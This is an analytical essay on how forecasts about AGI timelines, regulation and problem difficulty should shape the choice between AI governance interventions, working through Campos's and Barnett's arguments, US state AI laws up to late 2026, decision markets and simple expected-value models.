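In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, the AI governance researcher Siméon Campos (simeon_c, 2022) argued for choosing interventions by forecast. He gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arrived before 2030. For that scenario, he therefore favoured corporate governance, the rules and habits by which AI companies control their own work.

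The bar for "strong" is high. A footnote gives the example of forcing companies to cut their most advanced models off from outside networks during training. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans wouldn't count.

His reasons were mostly about time. Advocates first have to shift public opinion, because politicians respond only when their constituents care, and he thought a big enough shift in the United States would probably take more than seven years. Companies looked easier to reach because fewer than 15 of them were likely to build AGI first, and the two most likely, OpenAI and DeepMind, already had safety teams.

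The post gives a 75% chance that corporate governance is more promising if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later. This doesn't compare corporate governance with national policy, which could be the better choice in both cases. Misha Yagudin, commenting on the EA Forum, found such probabilities uninformative and wanted to know how much larger the expected returns were. A donor needs to know this too, and Campos didn't estimate it for either kind of work.

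### Objections to Campos

Haydn Belfield replied that governments would shape AI even if they never built it themselves. He compared AI to cyber weapons, which states fund and direct but private contractors largely develop. He also pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would require companies selling general-purpose models to manage risks and ensure human oversight.

Campos asked him for a rule softer than the one in the footnote but still useful against existential risk. He thinks national governments can be ambitious about issues that nobody is watching, but once voters and the media pay attention, governments do the least that will satisfy the electorate and the main stakeholders. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, that strong measures need strong public support. Both can be true only if the public comes to care about AI without demanding strict rules.

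Campos also conceded that if Belfield thought it more likely than not that governments would enter large partnerships with AI companies by 2030, he would want to put a significant share of resources into national policy, at least in the US and UK, to prevent really bad moves. The 70% forecast leaves out this kind of prevention because it covers only strong positive effects. But preventing a harmful policy also has a marginal effect, which could be large even if no good law ever passes.

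On the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, one reader argued that companies adopt costly safeguards when a powerful state makes them, and seldom because activists ask. If that is right, work on companies and work on national policy overlap. Another reader expected politics to change quickly after a serious AI incident, and wanted informed advisers in government before then.

Campos answered that a 30% chance of strong effects was still quite a lot. His point was that too many people were working on national policy and too few on companies, not that people should drop national policy. That claim is about neglectedness at the margin, and it could support his advice even without the 70% forecast.

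Suppose 400 people are working on a strict national law with a 30% chance of passing, and 100 on a company reform with a 60% chance. Suppose also that each doubling of staff shifts the log-odds of either outcome by the same amount. One more person's effect is then proportional to p(1 − p) divided by the existing staff, which gives 0.21/400 for the law and 0.24/100 for the reform. An extra person would therefore raise the reform's chance about 4.6 times as much as the law's. A factor of 4 comes from the difference in headcount and only 1.14 from the difference in forecasts.

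So the argument works if the headcounts are that lopsided and the law is worth less than 4.6 times as much as the reform. Campos gave no headcounts, and a law that binds every company could easily be worth more than 4.6 times as much as a reform at one company.

### The opposite forecast

Eleven months later, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who defended voting) predicted in *My Thoughts on the Social Response to AI Risk* (2023) that substantial regulation would come by default. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting an AI safety summit, and leading AI scientists had warned publicly of extinction. All this happened while AI had little economic impact, so Barnett expected stricter rules as that impact grew.

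He gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such requirements could include rigorous tests in a simulated environment or a second model that acts as a lie detector.

Barnett concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is good. He warned against copying the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks on films and software even when the copying was lawful. Some people think the law discouraged security research around the world. He favoured expert advice to policymakers over broad public campaigns.

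Several readers answered that the new policies hadn't come about on their own. Ulrik Horn, replying to Barnett on the EA Forum, suggested that they might have resulted from the money and work effective altruists had already put into AI policy. If so, the default Barnett observed included the effects of the work he wanted people to reconsider.

Another reader compared the United States with China, where worries about existential risk had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The EU had also drafted its AI Act before those worries became widespread. But key parts of Biden's order seemed to reflect worries about existential risk. This evidence suggests that governments would have regulated AI anyway, but that advocates changed what some of the rules were about. The comparison is loose, since China differs from the United States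 in much more than its number of AI safety advocates, but it supports Barnett's advice to work on the content of regulation.

Harrison Durland wanted base rates for how often political talk leads to political action. He feared that governments would delay, weaken their plans and move on to the next crisis. American states now provide a partial base rate. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 12%, but the count covers AI bills in general, and few of them probably concerned the most powerful models.

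### Two forecasts and one campaign

Campos expected strong national measures to fail, while Barnett expected governments to adopt substantial ones without much help. Both saw less value in campaigning for a national AI law. Campos also advised against publicising AGI risk if AGI is near, but mainly because he feared governments would join the race to build it.

The two arguments can't both be sound as general rules. Suppose the chance of a law passing rises from 30% to 75% over several years. A donor who followed both rules would refuse to fund a campaign for it at the start because the campaign would probably fail, and at the end because the law would probably pass anyway. In the logistic model, the campaign is most effective in between.

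| Forecast | Probability | p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos, strong national effects | 30% | 0.21 | 84% |
| Barnett, low end | 60% | 0.24 | 96% |
| Barnett, high end | 90% | 0.09 | 36% |

Campos's forecast reduces the campaign's effect by 16% from its maximum. A difference in responsiveness, crowding or the value of success could outweigh that many times over. Across Barnett's range, the reduction runs from almost nothing to nearly two thirds. A reduction at the high end is a real reason to look elsewhere, but not a decisive one if a national law is worth several times as much as the alternatives.

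A forecast matters much more for work whose value depends on whether the law passes. Improving a bill's text helps only if the bill becomes law, so its value is multiplied by P. Persuading a company to adopt a safeguard that the law would require anyway helps only if the law doesn't pass, so its value is multiplied by 1 − P. In the example below, the law is worth 100 units, the campaign raises a + kx in the logistic model by 0.1, and each of the other two projects is worth 10 units if it helps.

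| | Law 30% likely | Law 75% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for the law | 2.1 units | 1.9 units |
| Improving the text | 3 units | 7.5 units |
| The same safeguard at one company | 7 units | 2.5 units |

The sizes are invented, so the ranking within a column means little. The changes between columns are more informative. When the law goes from unlikely to likely, the campaign loses about a tenth of its value, the drafting work becomes two and a half times as valuable, and the company work loses almost two thirds of its value.

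This gives both writers a better argument than they seem to rely on. A pessimistic forecast favours Campos's work on companies, and an optimistic one favours Barnett's work on the quality of rules. Neither forecast shows that the campaign is futile. The case for company work also assumes that the law and the safeguard are substitutes. If legislators copy what a leading company already does, the safeguard may make a good law more likely, and the safeguard's value wouldn't fall as P rises.

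A forecast can decide the choice by itself when it is close to 0 or 1 and there are good grounds for that confidence. At 1%, a campaign has 4% of its maximum effect, so it would need an advantage of about 25 times in responsiveness and value to match one at 50%. But the forecast then has to be accurate to within a few points. If the true chance is 10% instead of 1%, the campaign is nine times as effective as the forecast implied. The same upward error of nine points at 30% would change its effect by only about 13%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for a law that nobody has drafted yet.

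### Whose efforts the forecast already includes

Barnett set up a question about his deception forecast on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. One reader objected that the question was about what will happen, while the dispute was about what would happen if people worried about AI risk didn't intervene. Barnett replied that predicting a world without intervention has little value because those people will almost certainly intervene.

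His answer is mostly right for one person. A graduate deciding whether to join the field should assume that everyone else will carry on. Suppose a law has a 75% chance of passing if a field of 500 people keeps working and a 40% chance if all of them stop. The field adds 35 percentage points, or 0.07 points per person on average, so the chance would still be roughly 74.9% without any one of them. The published forecast is therefore a good enough baseline for the graduate, although it doesn't show the 0.07 points that a person adds on average.

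The answer is wrong for the field as a whole, which Barnett was addressing. If all 500 people read the forecast and turned to other problems, the chance would drop to 40%, and acting on the forecast would have made it wrong. A foundation that pays half of the salaries is in nearly the same position. It has to ask what would happen if it withdrew, which it can't learn from a market forecast that assumes its support will continue.

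In a post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett does make the counterfactual claim that there will be a strong response to AI even if effective altruists do nothing. He expects this because societies usually overregulate new technologies, and he finds it hard to name one that is clearly underregulated. In that case, more pressure could push regulation past the best level, making the effect of advocacy negative.

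The claim has the right form, but there is little evidence for it. A reader of Barnett's earlier post named tobacco and asbestos, which governments took decades to restrain while profitable industries resisted. AI may resemble these more than a technology with few rich defenders. Even if Barnett's base rate is correct, it covers only the amount of regulation, and a country can have too many rules about chatbots and too few about loss of control.

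### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. For example, in a footnote, Barnett raised his range for the deception rules from 60–90% to 75–94% on the assumption that transformative AI (AI with enormous effects on the world) arrives before 2035. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on the outcome, and the market refunds every bet if the condition isn't met. The price then estimates the probability of the outcome given the condition.

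The economist Robin Hanson proposed using pairs of such markets to make decisions. A foundation deciding whether to fund a campaign for a bill would open one market on whether the bill passes if the foundation funds the campaign, and another on whether the bill passes if the foundation doesn't. If the first price is 44% and the second 18%, the funding seems to raise the bill's chance of passing by 26 percentage points, which looks like the ΔP that ordinary forecasts leave out.

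But the two prices can differ even if the campaign does almost nothing. Suppose half of all bills have a powerful sponsor. With a sponsor, a bill passes 50% of the time without the campaign and 52% with it. Without a sponsor, the figures are 10% and 12%. The campaign adds two percentage points in both cases. The foundation prefers bills that are likely to pass, so it funds campaigns for 80% of the bills that have a sponsor and 20% of those that don't.

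P(passes, given funding) = 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 12% = 44%

P(passes, given no funding) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The difference is 26 points, thirteen times the real effect. Both prices are accurate, but they differ mainly because of confounding: funded bills usually have sponsors, and sponsors get bills passed. If the foundation preferred to help bills in trouble, and funded 20% of those with a sponsor and 80% of those without, the prices would be 20% with funding and 42% without it. A useful campaign would then appear to lower the bill's chance of passing by 22 points.

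The bias disappears if traders know everything about the bill that influences the foundation's decision. Once they know whether it has a sponsor, the prices are 52% and 50% if it does, or 12% and 10% if it doesn't. But foundations often act on private conversations, and traders can then infer something about the bill from the decision. A foundation could avoid this bias by deciding a few cases by lottery and letting bets stand only in those cases, but it would have to accept the lottery's result even when it disliked it.

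Decision markets are also hard to use for small actions. Neyman estimated that a $7,000 donation would raise Alex Bores's chance of winning by 0.08 percentage points, which is too small to show up in a market that quotes whole percentages. Decision markets could help estimate the effect of a $10 million campaign or a party leader's endorsement, but an ordinary donor would still have to estimate the effect of funding a small share of that campaign.

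Conditional forecasts are more useful for estimating how much a policy would help if it were adopted. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts for its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with mandatory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on the models.

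On those figures, the two safeguards together would reduce annual risk by 1.1 percentage points once models are that capable. A campaign that raises the probability of their adoption by 0.1 percentage points would therefore reduce annual risk by 0.0011 percentage points, or about 1 in 90,000. The experts supplied V, but the campaigner still has to estimate ΔP. The 1.1 points could also be a poor estimate of V if some experts imagined that a world with mandatory screening would be better governed in other ways.

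### What governments had done by December 2026

Four years after Campos's post, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Three states had passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the three laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and adds independent audits.

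New York has begun preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. On 10 November 2026 it opened a portal where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

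The EU's AI Act, which was Belfield's example, became law in 2024, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

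None of these measures makes companies isolate their models during training. By Campos's standard, national policy has had no strong positive effect so far, and the most relevant American laws aren't national. Barnett can cite the same record as evidence that regulation arrived while AI's effects were still growing. Both have a fair claim because they judge success by different standards.

The record is also weak evidence about which probabilities were right. Campos's forecast applies only if AGI arrives before 2030, and Barnett's deadline is 2035. Suppose that in December 2022 one person gave a strict federal law a 30% chance of passing within seven years, and another gave it 5%. If such a law is equally likely to pass in any year, the first forecast implied an 82% chance of no such law by now, and the second a 97% chance. Four years without one therefore favour the second forecast by a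 factor of only 1.2. If legislation was always more likely towards the end of the period, the factor is even smaller.

Durland's worry about follow-through has held up better. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the first item in Barnett's evidence, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

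Much of the federal government's activity on AI during this time aimed at preemption, which means overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast notes that, as of late November, none of the main attempts at preemption was a statute.

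One effort to block a state bill did succeed. A Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was categorically opposed, and the bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. A forecaster who saw only the committee vote would have been far too optimistic about the bill's chances. The letter may not have been decisive, because some senators could have opposed the bill already. Still, the case resembles the earlier example of a bill whose fate depends on one party leader, and an extra supporter on the House committee would not have changed the outcome.

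These episodes support the concession that Campos made to Belfield. People working on national policy could have done a lot of good by stopping preemption, and a forecast about strong positive effects would not have counted that good. It is unclear how much good any of them did, though, since a 99 to 1 vote didn't depend on the last few lobbyists.

### The forecast for a federal law

The November 2026 elections have made a federal AI law look more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Still, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would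 need at least four Republican votes. They would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

A single probability for "Congress passes a frontier AI law" would cover very different laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. New York's law already requires transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's law also requires audits. In November Trahan proposed changing that clause to set a federal minimum, so that states could keep any law that is more protective. Obernolte hasn't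 yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

People disagree about which version would be better. At a panel Keith covered, Fiefia said a three-year freeze could stop states from responding to new risks. Matt Schruers of CCIA replied that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. A donor who agrees with Schruers may see preemption as a benefit, while one who agrees with Fiefia could regard a weak federal law as worse than none.

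Suppose a donor of the second kind values a federal law that sets a floor at 50 units and one that blocks stronger state laws at −20, and thinks each has a 20% chance of passing. The forecast for a federal law is therefore 40%. A campaign that raises that forecast by one point, split evenly between the two versions, is worth 0.15 units. Persuading the drafters to shift one point of probability from the blocking version to the floor leaves the forecast at 40% but is worth 0.7 units, nearly five times as much. By late November Trahan had released only a summary of her changes, so the wording that decides which state laws count as more protective was still open.

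## How does the ranking of interventions depend on the future one expects?

Campos recommended work on companies for one future in particular, in which AGI arrives before 2030. A donor who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can value an intervention separately in each future that might happen, and then add up the results:

value of an action = P(future 1) × effect in future 1 + P(future 2) × effect in future 2 + …

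Each effect in the formula is the action's marginal effect within a given future. The formula assumes that the action doesn't change the probability of each future. A campaign to slow down AI development could change those probabilities, so the formula would need an extra term for that change.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses the term "leverage" for the second factor in each product. A future has high leverage if the same effort changes the outcome more there than in other futures. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to how likely each future is than to how much they could do in it. The most likely future isn't necessarily the one to plan for, because the two factors multiply. A future that is a third as likely as another should get the same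 weight if the same effort does three times as much good there.

### Three interventions in two futures

The effects below are invented. They are in basis points of existential risk removed per $1 million.

| | Effect if AGI comes before 2030 | Effect if it comes later | Total if early AGI is 30% likely | Total if early AGI is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company governance | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
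| National legislation | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Training policy staff | 0 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

The figures are based on the assumption that today's leading companies would build AGI if it came early but might have lost their lead if it came later. Laws take years to pass and enforce, and newly trained advisers take years to reach influential posts.

At a forecast of 30%, training staff is the best use of the money and company governance is the worst. At 60% the order reverses, even though the interventions are the same. Company governance overtakes training as the best use at about 44%. Someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight should use their average, 45%, where company governance (0.028) and training (0.0275) are nearly tied.

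Legislation does some good in both futures, but it doesn't rank first at any probability one assigns to them, and it isn't the safest choice either. A donor who splits the money equally between company governance and training gets 0.025 in the early future, which is more than legislation achieves, and 0.03 in the later one, which is the same.

A change in leverage can also reverse the ranking when the forecast stays the same. If company governance removed 0.15 basis points in the early future instead of 0.05, its total at a 30% chance of early AGI would be 0.052. That would put it well above training, even though early AGI would be less than half as likely as late AGI.

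Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ too much to settle the choice of interventions. The philosopher Toby Ord collects several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a central 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his range runs from three years to a hundred. These forecasts are of somewhat different things, but that is unlikely to explain the 15-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians.

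In the invented table, Ord's forecast clearly favours training, because he gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, well below the 44% threshold. Kokotajlo's forecast is close to the threshold, so two people who accept his forecast could reasonably fund different interventions.

### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

The usual argument for planning around an early arrival of AGI is neglectedness. If AGI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing AGI within 20 years with AGI 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Under that assumption, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving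 the problem, so one extra unit of work adds an amount inversely proportional to the total.

His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the early future with the later one. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and took the medians:

- The early future was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, because people can see more clearly what it requires.
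- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, so an extra unit would count 10 times as much on the early one.

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early-focused work was about three times as valuable, even though the early future was much less likely.

This model treats the amount of future work as fixed. In his second model, work attracts more work, so raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The length of the wait then no longer matters, and an extra unit of work counts for more on the problem that has received less so far. The median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so in this second model work on the early problem is about two-thirds as valuable as work on the later one (0.22 × 3 = 0.66).

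Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates he received also varied widely, and replacing the 10 in the first model with the lowest of them, 1.4, cuts 3.3 to 0.46 and reverses the advice. His most robust conclusion was that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one future is usually better than a typical opportunity in the other.

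His "early" future ended in 2035, which many people would now call a medium timeline. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both in favour of early arrival. But far more people now work on the assumption that AGI is close, so a donor who used the old factor of 10 today could badly overstate how neglected the early future is.

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some kinds of work are better done later, because people see distant problems less clearly. Someone who spends a decade on a specific safety technique may later find that it addressed the wrong risk, or that others would have developed it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. This problem is much smaller for building a movement,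 improving an organisation's direction, and gaining general skills or political influence, and the benefits of such work accumulate for longer if it starts early. He guessed that it could be worth ten times as much if done sooner.

He recommended this kind of groundwork for the following decade, when the median estimate in a survey of experts was that human-level AI would arrive in 2040. That decade is over, and his own median estimate in 2026 was 2038, so the wait is now about half as long. The same reasoning therefore supports putting much more effort into specific work, such as drafting a testing rule. Some tasks also have to be done in sequence, however many people work on them, which is another reason to start the longest ones now.

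### What a safer future would be worth

Arguments from neglectedness are mostly about how far an effort reduces the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Forethought points out that a reduction in that risk is worth only as much as the future it saves. If S is the chance of avoiding a takeover and W is the expected value of the future without one, the total is S × W, and a small effort changes it by:

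change in value ≈ (change in S) × W + S × (change in W)

The first term covers work against takeover, and the second covers work such as preventing a coup carried out with AI. MacAskill and Taylor treated W as the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible one. They separately estimated it for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research, by multiplying four conditional probabilities. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

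| Given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
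| W | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the middle date is still the best for both of them. They think a sudden early jump in AI capabilities makes it easier for a small group to seize power. On the latest date, China is more likely to be ahead, and both put the risk of extreme power concentration at about 50% if China gains a decisive lead. The result therefore depends heavily on a judgement about Chinese and American politics decades from now.

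With these numbers, someone working against takeover should concentrate on 2027 if the risk reduction they can achieve in 2027 is at least 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) larger than in 2035. This treats the two dates as equally likely. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, the reduction in 2027 would have to be about 2.6 times as large as in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 3.1 times on MacAskill's.

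Forethought expects that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately will clear the lower bar, before any weighting by likelihood. For funders, Forethought leans towards dates nearer 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Money also has time to grow over a longer wait. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. Work that improves W looks best on the longest timelines, since the chance of avoiding a takeover is probably higher then. It is less clear whether people could improve W by more on those timelines, because the safety community may not stay as close to the leading AI companies as it is now.

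MacAskill and Taylor call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked the earliest date highest if they had made the estimates on a different day, so the ranking of the three dates is weak evidence. The multiplication is sounder, and it corrects an omission in the argument from neglectedness.

The expected date also affects the value of electing a particular candidate. Neyman attributed half the value of electing Bores to what he might do outside Congress, for instance in the cabinet. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, a politician first elected in November 2026 would have almost no time to reach such an office, so most of that value would be lost.

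### How hard the problem is

A donor can treat uncertainty about difficulty the same way as uncertainty about dates. Suppose, again using an invented number, that a piece of safety work improves the odds of success by about 10%, whatever the starting odds.

| If making AI safe is… | Probability | Chance of success without the work | Gain from the work | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 98% | 0.2 points | 0.08 points |
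| Moderately hard | 40% | 50% | 2.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 2% | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |

About 90% of the expected gain comes from the middle row, where the logistic slope is steepest. But real interventions respond to difficulty in different ways. Mandatory safety tests could be most useful in the middle case, while a treaty to halt development might be highly useful only if the problem is very hard. Failed research can also be useful. Convergence Analysis describes how the AI company Anthropic plans for three levels of difficulty. In the most pessimistic one, the failure of Anthropic's safety techniques would help convince others that the problem can't be solved.

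Dates and difficulty interact, so Convergence Analysis suggests considering them in a grid, for example three dates by three levels of difficulty. Each cell needs its own probability, which is usually not the product of the two separate ones. If early AGI is 30% likely and a very hard problem is 20% likely, the combination is 6% likely only if they are independent. It could be more likely than that, because faster progress gives people less time to test and correct each new system, or less likely, because today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

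Delaney describes how the overall level of risk can be used to argue for focusing on either an early or a late arrival of advanced AI. Someone who expects things to go well by default should worry about the unusual cases where they don't, which probably involve an early arrival. If disaster is the expected outcome, the cases to look for are those where success is still possible, and AI probably arrives late in those.

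Both arguments can be correct, given the beliefs of the people who hold them. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think early AGI is 30% likely. The optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AGI is early and 2% if it is late, while the pessimist puts it at 99% and 80%. If an action changes the odds of catastrophe by the same small proportion in both futures, the optimist gets 3.5 times as much expected benefit from the early future as from the late one, while the pessimist gets about 38 times as much from the late future as from the early one.

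Pessimism can also weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of the risk tend to have this effect because they lower the value of surviving this century. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, a civilisation that survives this one lasts five centuries on average, counting this one, whereas at a 1% risk it lasts a hundred. Removing one basis point of risk this century therefore saves 20 times as many expected centuries when the risk is 1%. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by expecting the danger to be temporary, but then needs a reason to think it will pass.

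### Measuring progress in log-odds

Every intervention's ΔP looks negligible to someone who puts the chance of success near zero. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI, suggested that people in this position aim instead to raise the log-odds of humanity's survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds is one bit of progress.

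| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

Each row counts as the same amount of progress, so the measure gives a pessimist a visible goal even when the probability barely moves. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working without first persuading themselves that their favourite plan would succeed. He warned that people who assume away one obstacle because "we're doomed otherwise" tend to do it again with the next. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each 20% likely to be true, is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being real.

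Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the goal but found Yudkowsky's description of it demotivating. Ladish compared the situation to a card game in which a player who is losing badly works out which draws could still win, and plays to benefit if one of them comes. Ladish conceded that this might encourage people to bet on unlikely outcomes that are comfortable to believe in. The safeguard is to find a real route to success before planning around it. It can then be reasonable to work on one necessary part of that route, such as a treaty's inspection rules, while doubting that the other parts will be achieved.

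The objection to ranking projects by log-odds is that expected value depends on the change in probability. Suppose two futures are equally likely. Project A raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.4% in the first, and project B raises it from 40% to 50% in the second. Measured in log-odds, A gains two bits and B about 0.6, so A looks more than three times as good. But A adds only 0.15 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while B adds 5, so a donor who wants to raise that chance as much as possible should fund B.

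Log-odds rank options correctly when applied to the overall probability of survival, because whatever raises one raises the other. But adding or averaging bits of log-odds across futures with different starting probabilities can misrank them. For example, equal odds of a future with a 1% chance of survival and one with a 25% chance give a 13% chance overall, which is better than a 10% chance in both futures. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 5.5%, which wrongly makes the first option look worse.

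One defence compares the measure to gambling. Someone who expects to make many more bets should try to grow their money by a good percentage each time, and small early gains matter because later ones multiply them. Ten projects that each double the odds would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about 51%. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points at the time, but without it the other nine would reach just 34%, so its marginal effect is nearly 17 points. This is a good reason not to dismiss early work whose immediate effect is tiny. But anyone who expects the other nine projects should not have put the chance of survival at 0.1%, since a forecast should include the work others will do. The defence works for people who have left that work out of their forecast, and they could correct the forecast instead.

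### Dividing the effort

People who agree on how likely each future is can still have good reason to do different things. Delaney thinks that employees of leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Suppose early AGI is 30% likely, and a company employee could do 10 units of good if it comes early, by improving safety practice at work, or 4 units if it comes later, by leaving to train policy staff. The expected value of staying is 3 units and of leaving 2.8, so the employee should plan for early AGI even though it is less likely. If a student would do only 1 unit of good through the company work and 3 through the training, the expected values are 0.3 and 2.1, so the student should plan for later AGI.

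The chance that transformative AI arrives early reduces the value of slow projects less than people tend to assume. Ord estimates in *Broad Timelines* that a book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after considering them. He acknowledges that the 80% figure isn't enough to settle the choice, because faster work may be worth more if AI arrives early. If the book is worth 1 unit when it has its effect in time, and a faster project is worth 3 units if AI arrives early and 0.5 if it arrives later, the faster project has the higher expected value, 1.0 against 0.8.

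A small donor has little reason to diversify if their $7,000 won't noticeably use up the best opportunity. A whole community spends enough to use up its best opportunities, so it should spread its resources. If each doubling of work adds the same benefit, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, and the stakes are equal whether AGI comes early or late, the best share for each future equals its probability. A community that thinks early AGI is 30% likely would put 30% of its resources there. If it already puts in 50%, the next dollar does 2.3 times as much good when spent on the later future as on the early one.

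Ord suspects that the AI safety community may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and begun to bet on one, though he admits that nobody knows the community's full portfolio. He is more confident that governments and the rest of society do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

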